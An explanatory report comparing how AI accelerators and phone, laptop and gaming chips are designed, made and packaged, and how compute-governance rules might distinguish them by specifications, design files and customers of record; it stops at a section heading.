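# AI accelerators and consumer chips: how their design, fabrication and packaging differ, and what that means for governing AI compute

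## How a chip is designed, made and packaged

AI accelerators are chips designed for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mainly in data centres. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for computer graphics) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Consumer chips are the main processors in phones, tablets and personal computers. Gaming graphics cards are a borderline case because people buy them for home computers, but they do much the same arithmetic as accelerators. Accelerators and consumer chips come from partly different design firms and end up in very different products, but they go through the same production stages in the same order, some of them in the same factories.

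Two example orders illustrate this, one for a Qualcomm phone processor and one for an NVIDIA accelerator. Qualcomm's processors run many Android phones.

### Design and masks

Neither company owns a factory for these chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors* (2018) calls a firm that only designs chips "fabless" and a firm that only manufactures them a "foundry". Intel is the main exception among consumer chip companies, because it makes many of its own PC processors. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC (2026) reported making 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, so each company's order is one of thousands.

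Engineers first describe in code what the circuit should do, simulate it, and then use specialised software to turn the description into a layout, a stack of geometric patterns with one for each layer of the chip. The layout has to follow the rules of a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent families are N5, N3 and N2, or "5 nanometre", "3 nanometre" and "2 nanometre". These lengths no longer refer to real features on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Because each node has its own rules, changing node or foundry late in the design process means redoing much of the layout.

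The finished layout goes to a mask maker. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a modern chip needs dozens of them. TSMC makes masks and sells them together with wafer production and packaging, so it can turn the layout of either an AI accelerator or a consumer chip into a finished part.

A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto silicon one rectangular field at a time. The field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², and in practice designers stop at a little over 800 mm². This maximum is called the reticle limit because a mask is also called a reticle. Phone processors are far smaller, but accelerator designers reach the limit, and those who want more silicon have to join several pieces inside one package. The limit has therefore become a unit for measuring packages. Focus Taiwan, a news service, reported in May 2026 that TSMC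 plans to start production in 2028 of a package 14 reticles in size, or about 12,000 mm².

### From wafer to die

AI accelerators and consumer chips are made on the same kind of production line. Each starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Workers and robots coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose the film to light through a mask, wash away part of it, and then etch, coat or implant the uncovered silicon. They repeat this cycle for each layer, which takes hundreds of steps in total. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles, each called a die once it is cut out. A simple chip has one die in its package, while a large accelerator may have several.

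Die size decides how much factory capacity an order uses. A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area *A* on a wafer of usable diameter *d* is

*N* ≈ π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*),

where the second term takes off the incomplete dies around the rim. With a usable diameter of 294 millimetres, a wafer holds about 610 dies of 100 mm² but only about 62 dies of 800 mm².

Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to catch a stray particle or have a flaw in its pattern. In the simplest model, flaws land at random with density *D*, and the yield for a die of area *A* is *e*^(−*AD*). At one flaw per 1,000 mm², about 90 per cent of the small dies would work, against 45 per cent of the large ones. Each wafer would then produce about 555 good small dies or 28 good large ones, a twentyfold difference in output from an eightfold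 difference in area. Manufacturers do better in practice, partly because they can switch off a few faulty units on a large die and still sell the die. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the research institute estimates the parts that go into AI chips, puts die yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 per cent, with larger dies at the lower end.

Testing starts before the wafer is cut. A machine probes each die, touching its contacts with fine needles, and records which dies respond correctly. A precision saw then separates the dies. At this stage, phone processors and accelerators are both bare pieces of silicon that cannot yet be soldered to a circuit board.

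### Packaging, final test and delivery

The package protects the die and connects it to the board. Qualcomm buys packaging and testing in two ways, according to its *Corporate Responsibility Report*. Under its "turnkey" model, the foundry delivers packaged, tested chips. Under its "two-stage" model, Qualcomm buys wafers or loose dies from the foundry and hires separate firms to add the solder bumps, probe the wafer, assemble the package and do most of the final testing. These firms are called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), and large ones include ASE and Amkor. The foundry that made a phone chip's silicon may therefore never handle the finished chip.

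Any processor needs DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory that holds data while a program runs. Specialised companies make DRAM in their own factories. A phone's DRAM usually sits in a separate package, on top of the processor or beside it. An accelerator's DRAM sits inside the processor's package, in vertical stacks called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor die and the stacks lie side by side on an interposer, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes as a thin silicon wiring layer with short, dense connections between logic and memory. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. TSMC also makes a thinner kind of package, InFO, which first reached large volumes in iPhone processors.

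A mistake at this stage is expensive, because a failed package takes a working processor die and its memory with it. Epoch AI allows for the loss when it works back from finished accelerators to the wafers behind them:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

An order for 100,000 single-die accelerators uses about 2,400 wafers if each wafer holds 62 dies, the die yield is 70 per cent and the packaging yield is 97 per cent. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 95 to 99 per cent for mature CoWoS. The same number of accelerators with two such dies each would need twice as many wafers.

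NVIDIA names the firms involved in these steps in its annual filing of February 2026. It buys wafers from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. It uses CoWoS for packaging. Contractors including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. A similar supply chain is also developing in the United States. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) lists chip manufacturing with TSMC in Arizona, packaging with Amkor and SPIL, and assembly of AI supercomputers with Foxconn and Wistron in Texas.

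After final testing, the two orders are delivered in different forms. Qualcomm's customer receives packaged chips and solders them into phones. NVIDIA typically delivers its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or complete racks, with the networking and software that make many chips work as one machine. NVIDIA also sells gaming chips for desktop and laptop PCs, so the supplier's name is not enough to tell whether a chip is an AI accelerator or a consumer chip.

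### How long the stages take

Design is the longest stage, usually taking years, and making the masks then takes weeks. Published manufacturing times exclude both stages because they start when a wafer enters the factory. EMSNow, a trade publication, gives about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for the advanced processes relevant to both orders here. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a further 4 to 8 weeks for final assembly and test of chips in general. Accelerators take somewhat longer. Epoch AI allows 1 to 4 weeks to test and cut the wafer, then about 8 weeks for CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing.

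| Stage | Phone processor | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Years | Years |
| Masks | Weeks | Weeks |
| Wafer fabrication, advanced node | 14–20 weeks | 14–20 weeks |
| Wafer test and cutting | Often counted with the next stage | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging and final test | 4–8 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Total from the start of the wafer | About 18–28 weeks | About 23–32 weeks |

The totals are rough because they add figures from sources that count differently, and because the phone column uses figures for chips in general. EMSNow's own total of up to 26 weeks falls within both ranges. A new product can take longer, since EMSNow estimates that it takes around 24 weeks to perfect a process and raise its yield and volume.

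Qualcomm's *Q3FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 30 July, reports that the company had begun wafer production for two custom data-centre chips and expected revenue from them in the December quarter. That quarter ends about 22 weeks after the call, which fits the figures above. Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer in this example, is therefore becoming a designer of data-centre chips too. An accelerator that reaches a data centre today began as a wafer roughly half a year ago, so anyone who counts only finished chips learns of that production late.

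### Why governments take an interest

Compute governance is the use of control over computing hardware, or of knowledge about it, to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the developed form of the argument for it, and credits T. Hwang with being among the first to point to the role of compute, in 2018. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper identifies four properties that matter for governance. First, large AI systems need thousands of chips in big, power-hungry buildings, which outsiders can detect. Second, the owner of a chip can prevent others from using it. Third, chips and their speed are easy to count. Fourth, very few firms make them. At the time of writing, NVIDIA held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design,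 TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only builder of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC relies. On this argument, a government with access to one of these points in the supply chain could see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless projects.

Much of this concentration is not specific to AI. ASML's machines and TSMC's advanced lines also serve other customers, and Epoch AI lists smartphones, PCs and networking chips among the products that use the same leading-edge wafers. Sastry and colleagues want compute governance to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, but that exclusion only works if someone can tell the chips apart at the point where the rule applies. Makers of ordinary electronics also have little room to absorb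 higher costs at present. Qualcomm (2026) told investors in July that costs were rising across wafer fabrication, assembly, testing, advanced packaging and memory, which covers nearly every stage after design. A badly placed rule would add to those costs.

At each stage, from the design file to the finished rack, we can ask whether an outsider can tell if the order is for phones or for AI, and how a rule imposed there would affect ordinary electronics.

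## Telling the two kinds of chip apart by their design

Design is the earliest stage at which an outsider could tell an order for phone chips from an order for AI chips. A phone processor does many different jobs on a few watts, while an AI accelerator does mainly one kind of arithmetic on as much power as its cooling can handle. TSMC now plans for the two separately. *Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC* (Hutcheson, 2026) describes the company's April 2026 roadmap as having one branch for mobile chips, where the limits are cost and power, and another for AI and high-performance computing, where the limits are performance and heat. Gaming graphics cards and the largest laptop chips fit neither description well, so they are the hardest chips for any method to classify.

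### What fills the die

Apple's A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro, has six CPU cores, seven graphics cores and a 32-core Neural Engine (Apple, 2026). The CPU cores run the operating system and apps, while the Neural Engine runs small AI models and helps process photographs. A phone chip also has blocks for video, display and security, and a camera processor that turns raw sensor readings into pictures. Qualcomm and MediaTek usually put the cellular modem on the same die, whereas Apple puts its modem and Wi-Fi circuits on separate chips.

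Apple does not publish the size of the A20 Pro. The Dimensity 9500, a MediaTek processor for Android phones, is a rough guide. Kurnal (2025), in *MediaTek Dimensity 9500*, puts its die at 136.1 mm² and estimates it holds 27.3 billion transistors. The chip has eight CPU cores of three types, so the phone can run light tasks on the slower cores to save battery.

The central block of an accelerator is the matrix unit. Google's version is a grid of simple cells. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes numbers on to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. The grid in TPU v2, Google's first chip for training AI models, had 128 by 128 cells, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, for a total of 32,768 operations per cycle (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers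 from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, has grids of 256 by 256 cells.

A vector unit beside the grids handles operations other than matrix multiplication, and 128 MB of on-chip memory holds the numbers in use. SparseCores, smaller processors that look up scattered data, typically take about 5 per cent of the die. Google has not published how the rest of the die is divided in recent TPUs. Its first TPU, from 2015, could run models but not train them. The matrix unit took about a quarter of that chip's die and the main on-chip memory almost a third. Control circuits took only about 2 per cent, because a separate CPU in the same server did the general work. Ironwood also relies on separate CPUs, with one CPU host for every four TPUs.

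Accelerators also need a lot of circuitry for moving data on and off the die. Ironwood connects to eight stacks of HBM and has six links to neighbouring TPUs. On-chip memory cannot replace the HBM, because memory cells have shrunk more slowly than logic. Jouppi and colleagues report that the on-chip memory of Google's training TPUs grew only fourfold between 2017 and 2025, while the chips' peak speed at 16-bit precision grew about fiftyfold.

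NVIDIA's accelerators and gaming cards both contain many small processors with built-in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. In a conference presentation, NVIDIA (2025) described its gaming chips as the "same architecture" as Blackwell Ultra, its data-centre chip. The chips differ mostly in the circuitry around the processors. Blackwell Ultra has eight HBM controllers and ports for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the same generation, has neither. According to NVIDIA's specifications, it has 680 tensor cores, along with 170 cores for tracing rays of light, 680 units for applying surface textures, and five blocks for encoding and decoding video.

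### The specifications side by side

The table uses the makers' own figures where they exist. Arithmetic speed is in trillions of operations per second, without the doubling NVIDIA claims when half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Precision, such as "4-bit", is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| | A20 Pro (phone) | M4 Max (laptop) | RTX 5090 (gaming card) | Blackwell Ultra (NVIDIA accelerator) | TPU 8t (Google accelerator) |
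|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | Not published | Not published | 750 mm² | Two dies of about 800 mm² | Not published |
| Transistors | Not published | Not published | 92.2 billion | 208 billion | Not published |
| Power | Not published | Not published | 575 W | About 1,000 W (B200) | Not published |
| Arithmetic speed | About 70, precision not stated | 38, precision not stated | 1,676 at 4-bit | 15,000 at 4-bit | 12,600 at 4-bit |
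| Memory capacity | Not published | Up to 128 GB | 32 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 115 GB/s | 546 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | Up to 8,000 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s |
| Links to other chips | None | Ordinary ports only | About 128 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s |

MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) puts the Neural Engine of the last three iPhone generations at about 35 trillion operations per second. Apple claims that the A20 Pro has twice the AI processing power of the A19 Pro, which gives about 70 trillion. Apple also claims 50 per cent more memory bandwidth but gives no absolute figure, so the 115 GB/s is an estimate. Notebookcheck puts the A19 Pro's memory connection at 64 bits wide. If each bit carries 9.6 billion transfers per second, a common rate for fast phone memory, the A19 Pro would have 76.8 GB/s and the A20 Pro about 115. The claimed increase also fits leaks that the connection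 was widened to 96 bits, though Apple has not confirmed the width.

The M4 Max dates from 2024, and its figure of 38 trillion operations covers only the Neural Engine. The chip's graphics cores can also run AI models and are much larger than the Neural Engine, but Apple does not give a comparable figure for them. The figure for the whole chip is therefore higher. MacRumors reports that the newer M6, like the A20 Pro, has a doubled Neural Engine.

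NVIDIA gives a transistor count for Blackwell Ultra but describes its dies only as "reticle-sized". The area and power estimates come from Lynskey's slides, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, and are for the B200, the previous version of the chip.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the figures for the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training. Google does not publish the TPU 8t's power consumption, and estimates for its predecessor, Ironwood, differ. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 600 W per chip. XPU.pub gets about 1 kW by dividing Google's figure of nearly 10 MW for a full system by its 9,216 chips. The system total may include equipment other than the TPUs, which would explain part of the gap.

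Published link speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they cover one direction or both. Jouppi and colleagues count one direction, which gives 100 GB/s for each of Ironwood's six links, or 600 GB/s per chip. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 GB/s, which covers both directions. The 2,400 GB/s figure for the TPU 8t comes from Gupta and Mugazambi's statement that its bandwidth is double the previous generation's.

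### How fast each chip can run a model

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training has set, and it writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up

8 billion × 4 bits = 32 billion bits = 4 GB.

To generate one token for one user, the chip has to use practically every parameter once. None of these chips has room for 4 GB on the die, so the parameters have to come from main memory again for each token. That sets an upper limit:

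tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model.

The A20 Pro can generate at most 115 ÷ 4, or about 29, tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The limit is about 137 for the M4 Max, 448 for the RTX 5090, 1,632 for the TPU 8t and 2,000 for Blackwell Ultra. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip must also read its stored record of the conversation. Software can partly get around the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass through the parameters.

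Memory bandwidth limits speed here far more than arithmetic does. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 16 billion operations. At 70 trillion operations per second, the A20 Pro could in theory do the arithmetic for more than 4,000 tokens per second, but its memory can deliver the parameters for only 29. The gap is wider for Blackwell Ultra, which has the arithmetic capacity for over 900,000 tokens per second but the bandwidth for only 2,000.

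While writing answers, a chip can use its spare arithmetic only if it serves many people at once. A data centre can read each parameter once and apply it to hundreds of users' requests. By the same calculation, Blackwell Ultra would need about 470 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit. A phone with one user can use extra arithmetic to process the many tokens of a long prompt together, but a large matrix unit would mostly sit idle while the phone writes the answer. This is a good reason for phone designers to use the area for something else.

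The balance between memory and arithmetic also differs between accelerators. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google presented the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's speakers argued that running models takes more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than training them. The 8i therefore has about a third more memory bandwidth than the 8t and three times the on-chip memory, but a fifth less arithmetic speed.

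### Why large models and training need more than a phone

A model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 200 GB. High-end phones usually have 12 to 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and apps share, so the model does not fit. Even with 200 GB attached, an A20 Pro would take about 1.7 seconds per token at 115 GB/s. The model is also too big for the RTX 5090 and the M4 Max. It fits on one Blackwell Ultra and barely fits on one TPU 8t. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the rest still have to be in memory in case they are used for the next token.

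Training takes far more memory than running the same model. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the parameter at high precision, the latest correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. The 8-billion-parameter model, which needs 4 GB to run, needs about 128 GB to train, not counting the text it learns from.

Training on one chip would also take far too long, so developers divide the training text among many. Each chip computes corrections from its own share of the text, and then all the chips average their corrections before any of them can continue. At 2 bytes each, the corrections for 8 billion parameters come to 16 GB. In the usual arrangement, where the chips pass data around a ring, each chip sends about twice that, 32 GB, at every step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Blackwell Ultra can send 900 GB/s in one direction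 over NVLink, so it would need about 0.04 seconds per step for the exchange. An RTX 5090 has only PCI Express, the standard slot for expansion cards, and would need about half a second. Over a 1 GB/s connection, which would be fast for a phone, the exchange would take 32 seconds.

The RTX 5090 also does the arithmetic more slowly, so a half-second delay matters less than the comparison suggests. Memory is the bigger problem. Each copy of the model needs 128 GB and the card has only 32 GB, so the owner would have to spread each copy over at least four cards, which would then have to exchange data during each step as well as at the end. Larger models need more cards per copy and therefore exchange more data. Google connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips directly to one another for this kind of work.

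### Gaming cards and large laptop chips

Any row of the table that has figures for both phone chips and accelerators is enough to tell them apart. Gaming cards and large laptop chips are harder to distinguish from accelerators, because each feature that might be used to separate them gives a different answer.

Transistor count is the worst of these measures for telling the two kinds of chip apart. Apple says the M3 Max, its top laptop chip of 2023, has 92 billion transistors, about as many as the RTX 5090. NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra's 208 billion is 2.6 times as many as its Hopper generation of accelerators has, which puts Hopper, including the widely used H100, at about 80 billion. A limit low enough to include the H100 would therefore also include the M3 Max. The count also doesn't distinguish transistors in CPU cores from those in matrix units, and newer processes fit more of them into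 the same space. On Kurnal's estimate, the Dimensity 9500 phone chip has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, against 123 million for the RTX 5090. Die area is better for separating accelerators from phone chips but not from gaming cards, because the RTX 5090's 750 mm² is close to the size of each Blackwell Ultra die.

Arithmetic speed separates the two kinds of chip better, provided that everyone uses the same precision. NVIDIA's specifications for the RTX 5090 list speeds from about 105 to 3,352 trillion operations per second, depending on the precision and on whether the chip skips zeros. At 4 bits and without skipping, Blackwell Ultra is nine times as fast as the RTX 5090. At 16 bits, the RTX 5090 reaches 209.5 trillion, against 918 trillion for Trillium, the TPU generation before Ironwood. The gap is wide enough to set a threshold in, but the threshold would have to rise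 over time as consumer chips get faster. The RTX 5090 is faster than TPU v3, which Google used in its training supercomputers from 2018 and which reached 123 trillion. Laptop chips are some way below such a threshold for now, though checking them requires adding up the speeds of several blocks. Apple puts AI circuits in the graphics cores as well as in the Neural Engine, and in the A20 Pro it has added them to the CPU cores too.

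Memory bandwidth distinguishes laptop chips from the current accelerators, which have more than ten times the bandwidth of the M4 Max, but it doesn't reliably distinguish gaming cards. Trillium has 1,638 GB/s according to Google Cloud, slightly less than the RTX 5090's 1,792, so any threshold low enough to include Trillium would also include the card. Memory capacity is even less reliable. Trillium and the RTX 5090 both have 32 GB, while the M4 Max can have 128 GB. The laptop can therefore run a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes 35 GB and doesn't fit on the much faster gaming card. The kind of memory is a better clue than the amount, because accelerators like these use HBM and the consumer chips in the table do not.

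Link bandwidth separates the two kinds of chip most clearly. The consumer RTX 5090 has about 128 GB/s through its expansion slot, while Google's Trillium accelerator has 800 GB/s between chips, and even TPU v2 had 496 GB/s in 2017. Fast links between chips are also hard to justify as a consumer feature, because hardly anyone needs to join dozens of home computers into one machine.

This mark has exceptions in both directions. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, has a 2,500 GB/s connection along one edge of the die so that Apple can join two dies in one package and sell the pair as a desktop processor, the M1 Ultra. A check for fast connections would have to exclude those that stay inside the package. Conversely, some chips that run AI models in data centres have no special links. Lynskey lists the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card with 96 GB of memory that uses the same die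 as the RTX 5090. A card like that can run quite large models alone, and a rule based on links would miss it.

On this evidence, the best test therefore combines links with arithmetic speed at a fixed precision. It correctly classifies all five chips in the table, and Trillium as well. It still groups the professional card with the gaming cards.

The importance of gaming cards depends on how many someone could gather. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 16 of them match about 76 RTX 5090s. By memory bandwidth, at 3,350 GB/s for each H100, they match only 30. A small company could own that many cards for making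 animated films. Slow links between the cards would make them poor at training a large model, but they could still run many copies of a small one.

### What a design file can and cannot show

A foundry can recognise much of a chip's layout even if it arrives without useful labels. Analysts already work out a chip's floorplan from the finished die, without the designer's help. *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, sold by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, gives separate totals for the area of logic, memory, analogue circuits and connections in a Huawei phone processor. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* shows an image of the RTX 5090's die on which Kurnal has marked the cache, processors and memory controllers. A foundry has the original layout, so it should be able to do at least as well.

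It could look for large, regular grids of multipliers, the type of memory controller along the edges, and the number of outside links. A camera processor or modem would strongly suggest a phone chip. Finer distinctions may also be possible. At Hot Chips, Google's speakers showed two unnamed TPUs, a smaller one with six HBM stacks and a larger one with eight, and asked which was for training. Most of the audience, who had reportedly all received the slides in advance, answered correctly.

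Speed is harder to read from a layout. A chip's peak speed is the number of matrix units, times the operations that each does per cycle, times the number of cycles per second. For the RTX 5090 at 16 bits this is

680 × 128 × 2.407 billion ≈ 209.5 trillion operations per second.

An inspector could read the 128 from the layout but not the 680, because the die has 768 tensor cores and NVIDIA switches some of them off in this product. The layout also doesn't determine the clock speed, which the maker can set after manufacture to suit the cooling and the market. The inspector could therefore calculate a rough maximum for the chip's performance, but not the performance of the product that customers will buy.

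Several of the marks discussed above are not properties of the die. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 share one die layout, but the PRO 6000 has three times as much memory. Each Blackwell Ultra die has about 104 billion transistors, not many more than a large laptop chip, and two of them become one accelerator only when they are packaged together. An inspector who saw only one die would have to infer the second from the part of the die that connects to it. The inspector would also need to know who the customer is, because the layout doesn't show how many wafers the customer will order or whether the cards will go to a games shop or a server room.

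## Finding out who designed a chip and who ordered it

A customer's name doesn't reliably show whether a wafer is for AI accelerators or consumer chips, because the same firm may design both. The usual lists have NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon as accelerator designers and Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel and AMD as consumer chip designers. AMD is on both lists, and most of the others could be too.

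| Firm | Phone and computer chips | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GeForce gaming cards; GB10, with MediaTek | Blackwell, Rubin |
| AMD | Ryzen processors, Radeon graphics cards | Instinct |
| Google | Tensor, for Pixel phones | TPU |
| Amazon | None | Trainium |
| Apple | A-series for iPhones, M-series for Macs | None for sale, but runs AI on its own servers |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon | Dragonfly AI200; custom chips |
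| MediaTek | Dimensity | Google's TPU 8t, on most recent accounts |
| Intel | Core | Gaudi |

Amazon is the only one of the eight with no phone or computer processor of its own. It sells tablets, but other firms supply their processors. Google calls its phone processor Tensor, which is easy to confuse with the Tensor Processing Unit in its data centres. Apple sells no accelerators, but since 2024 it has run some of its AI features on servers with its own chips. The first of these servers reportedly used the M2 Ultra, a desktop processor, so the same design could end up in a desktop computer or a data centre.

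NVIDIA is also moving further into personal computers. MediaTek told investors that the two companies had jointly developed the GB10 for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *聯發科AI ASIC 9月出貨 明年營收挑戰160億美元* that a product combining an NVIDIA graphics processor with a MediaTek processor went on sale in mid-October 2026.

The eight firms also use the same generation of TSMC's technology, the N3 family. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists N3 phone and PC chips from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, and N3 accelerators from the other four.

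### Phone-chip firms in the data centre

Qualcomm has a strong reason to look beyond phones. Observer's *Qualcomm Boss Cristiano Amon Targets $10B in Car Chips* (2026) reports that its handset sales fell 26 per cent to $5.1 billion in the quarter to 27 September 2026, partly because Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. Qualcomm is aiming for $5 billion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027, about as much as its handsets now bring in over three months, and more than $15 billion by fiscal 2029.

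In September, Qualcomm also disclosed an agreement with Amazon covering up to $60 billion in payments for chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services, though Observer notes that Amazon may spend much less.

Qualcomm's own accelerator, the Dragonfly AI200, is at an earlier stage. Qualcomm announced on 17 November that selected customers could evaluate it through Cirrascale, a cloud provider. Each card holds 768 GB of LPDDR, the kind of memory phones use, and the cards connect over PCI Express, according to UDN's *高通 Dragonfly AI200解決方案 宣布攜手 Cirrascale 開放客戶評估*. An inspector looking for HBM or special links between chips could therefore miss the AI200, although Qualcomm sells it in liquid-cooled racks for running very large models.

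MediaTek is further along. It began shipping its first AI accelerator in September 2026 and expected $2.5 billion of revenue from it in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). The whole company's revenue in the third quarter was $5.16 billion. UDN reports that MediaTek expects $16 billion from this project in 2027. That is more than its revenue from all products in the first nine months of 2026, which UDN's *聯發科第3季營收締新猷 勁揚一成* puts at NT$469 billion, or about $14.4 billion. If the forecast holds, many accelerator orders will soon carry the name of a company known mostly for phone chips.

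The two businesses also overlap inside MediaTek. Peddie (2026), in *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets*, says that the company's phone AI processors and data-centre chips share design teams, process nodes and SerDes blocks. A SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) is a circuit that turns many slow streams of data into one fast stream and back again, so that chips can exchange data over fewer wires. Because the design teams are shared, an inspector could not tell whether a chip was meant for phones or data centres by finding out which engineers had designed it.

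### Who does what on a custom accelerator

Apple and NVIDIA design their chips and buy the wafers themselves. Google and Amazon design accelerators with help from intermediary firms called ASIC partners (an ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip for one kind of job). Google's long-running partner is Broadcom, a US chip company. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from Marvell, another US chip company, and Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services firm, according to Epoch AI.

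The cloud company typically decides what the chip should do and designs the main computing circuits. The partner may supply finished blocks such as SerDes, turn the design into a layout, develop the package and manage production. How they divide the work varies and is usually secret. MediaTek (2026) told investors in April that it was adding value in "silicon and packaging both", but its chief executive, Rick Tsai, refused to discuss a customer's chip architecture. Peddie says that MediaTek designed the communication die in Google's Ironwood.

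The foundry's customer of record is the firm that places the wafer order. TSMC does not publish the customer for each chip, but the evidence suggests that for custom accelerators it is the outside partner, such as Broadcom. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says that Broadcom will "develop and supply" future TPUs for Google. Epoch AI cannot use Google's or Amazon's inventories to estimate how many chips each company has in production, because external partners handle the manufacturing. MediaTek said in April that it had secured capacity for its accelerator in 2027.

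The size of MediaTek's expected revenue also suggests that it sells chips, not only design work. Analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited in UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, expects Google to ship 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027 and MediaTek to supply 45 to 50 per cent of them, or 3.6 to 4.5 million chips. MediaTek's forecast of $16 billion then works out to about $3,600 to $4,400 per chip, which would be very high for a design fee alone. This is only a rough check because it combines a company forecast with an analyst's estimate.

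| Chip | Main designer | Likely customer of record | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A20 Pro | Apple | Apple | Apple's phone customers |
| Snapdragon | Qualcomm | Qualcomm | Customers of many phone brands |
| Blackwell | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Ironwood | Google, with Broadcom | Broadcom | Google, Anthropic |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | An external partner | Amazon and its cloud customers |

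The customer of record can change even if the chip's designer stays the same. Under customer-owned tooling, the cloud company takes over more of the layout work and can itself order wafers from the foundry, while still buying individual blocks or services from a partner. When an analyst asked MediaTek about this trend in April, Tsai replied that the company would provide different degrees of value to different customers, and that it also helps customers build up their own capabilities.

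The chip's eventual user may be yet another company. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* reports that Broadcom had six customers for custom accelerators in the quarter to July 2026. It shipped large numbers of Ironwood chips to both Google and the AI developer Anthropic, and Anthropic overtook Google as its largest customer. A foundry that received a Broadcom order for Ironwood dies could recognise Google's design without knowing whether Google or Anthropic would use them.

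### The confusion over the TPU 8t

Outsiders can get the design partner wrong even for a well-known chip. When Google announced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026, heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reported that Broadcom had worked on the 8t, the training chip, and that MediaTek was leading work on the 8i. NAND Research reported the same split, with code names.

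Later evidence suggests the opposite. An analyst on MediaTek's April call inferred from Google's announcement that MediaTek's project was the training chip, and called this "a bit surprising". Tsai would not say which chip it was. By September, Toyo Keizai was reporting that Broadcom had begun volume shipments of the 8i to Google, and in November Kuo attributed the 8t to MediaTek in his estimates. The later account is more convincing because it fits what Broadcom was shipping. Kuo also expects the AI developer OpenAI to buy about 12 million 8t chips outright in 2028 and 2029. On that estimate, Google would design the chips, MediaTek would supply them and OpenAI would own them.

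You can't tell who works for whom from investments either. MediaTek helps Google build an accelerator that competes with NVIDIA's. Reuters reports that NVIDIA nonetheless bought $3.5 billion of the $3.9 billion in convertible bonds that MediaTek issued in August, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought some too.

### Shared designs, software and costs

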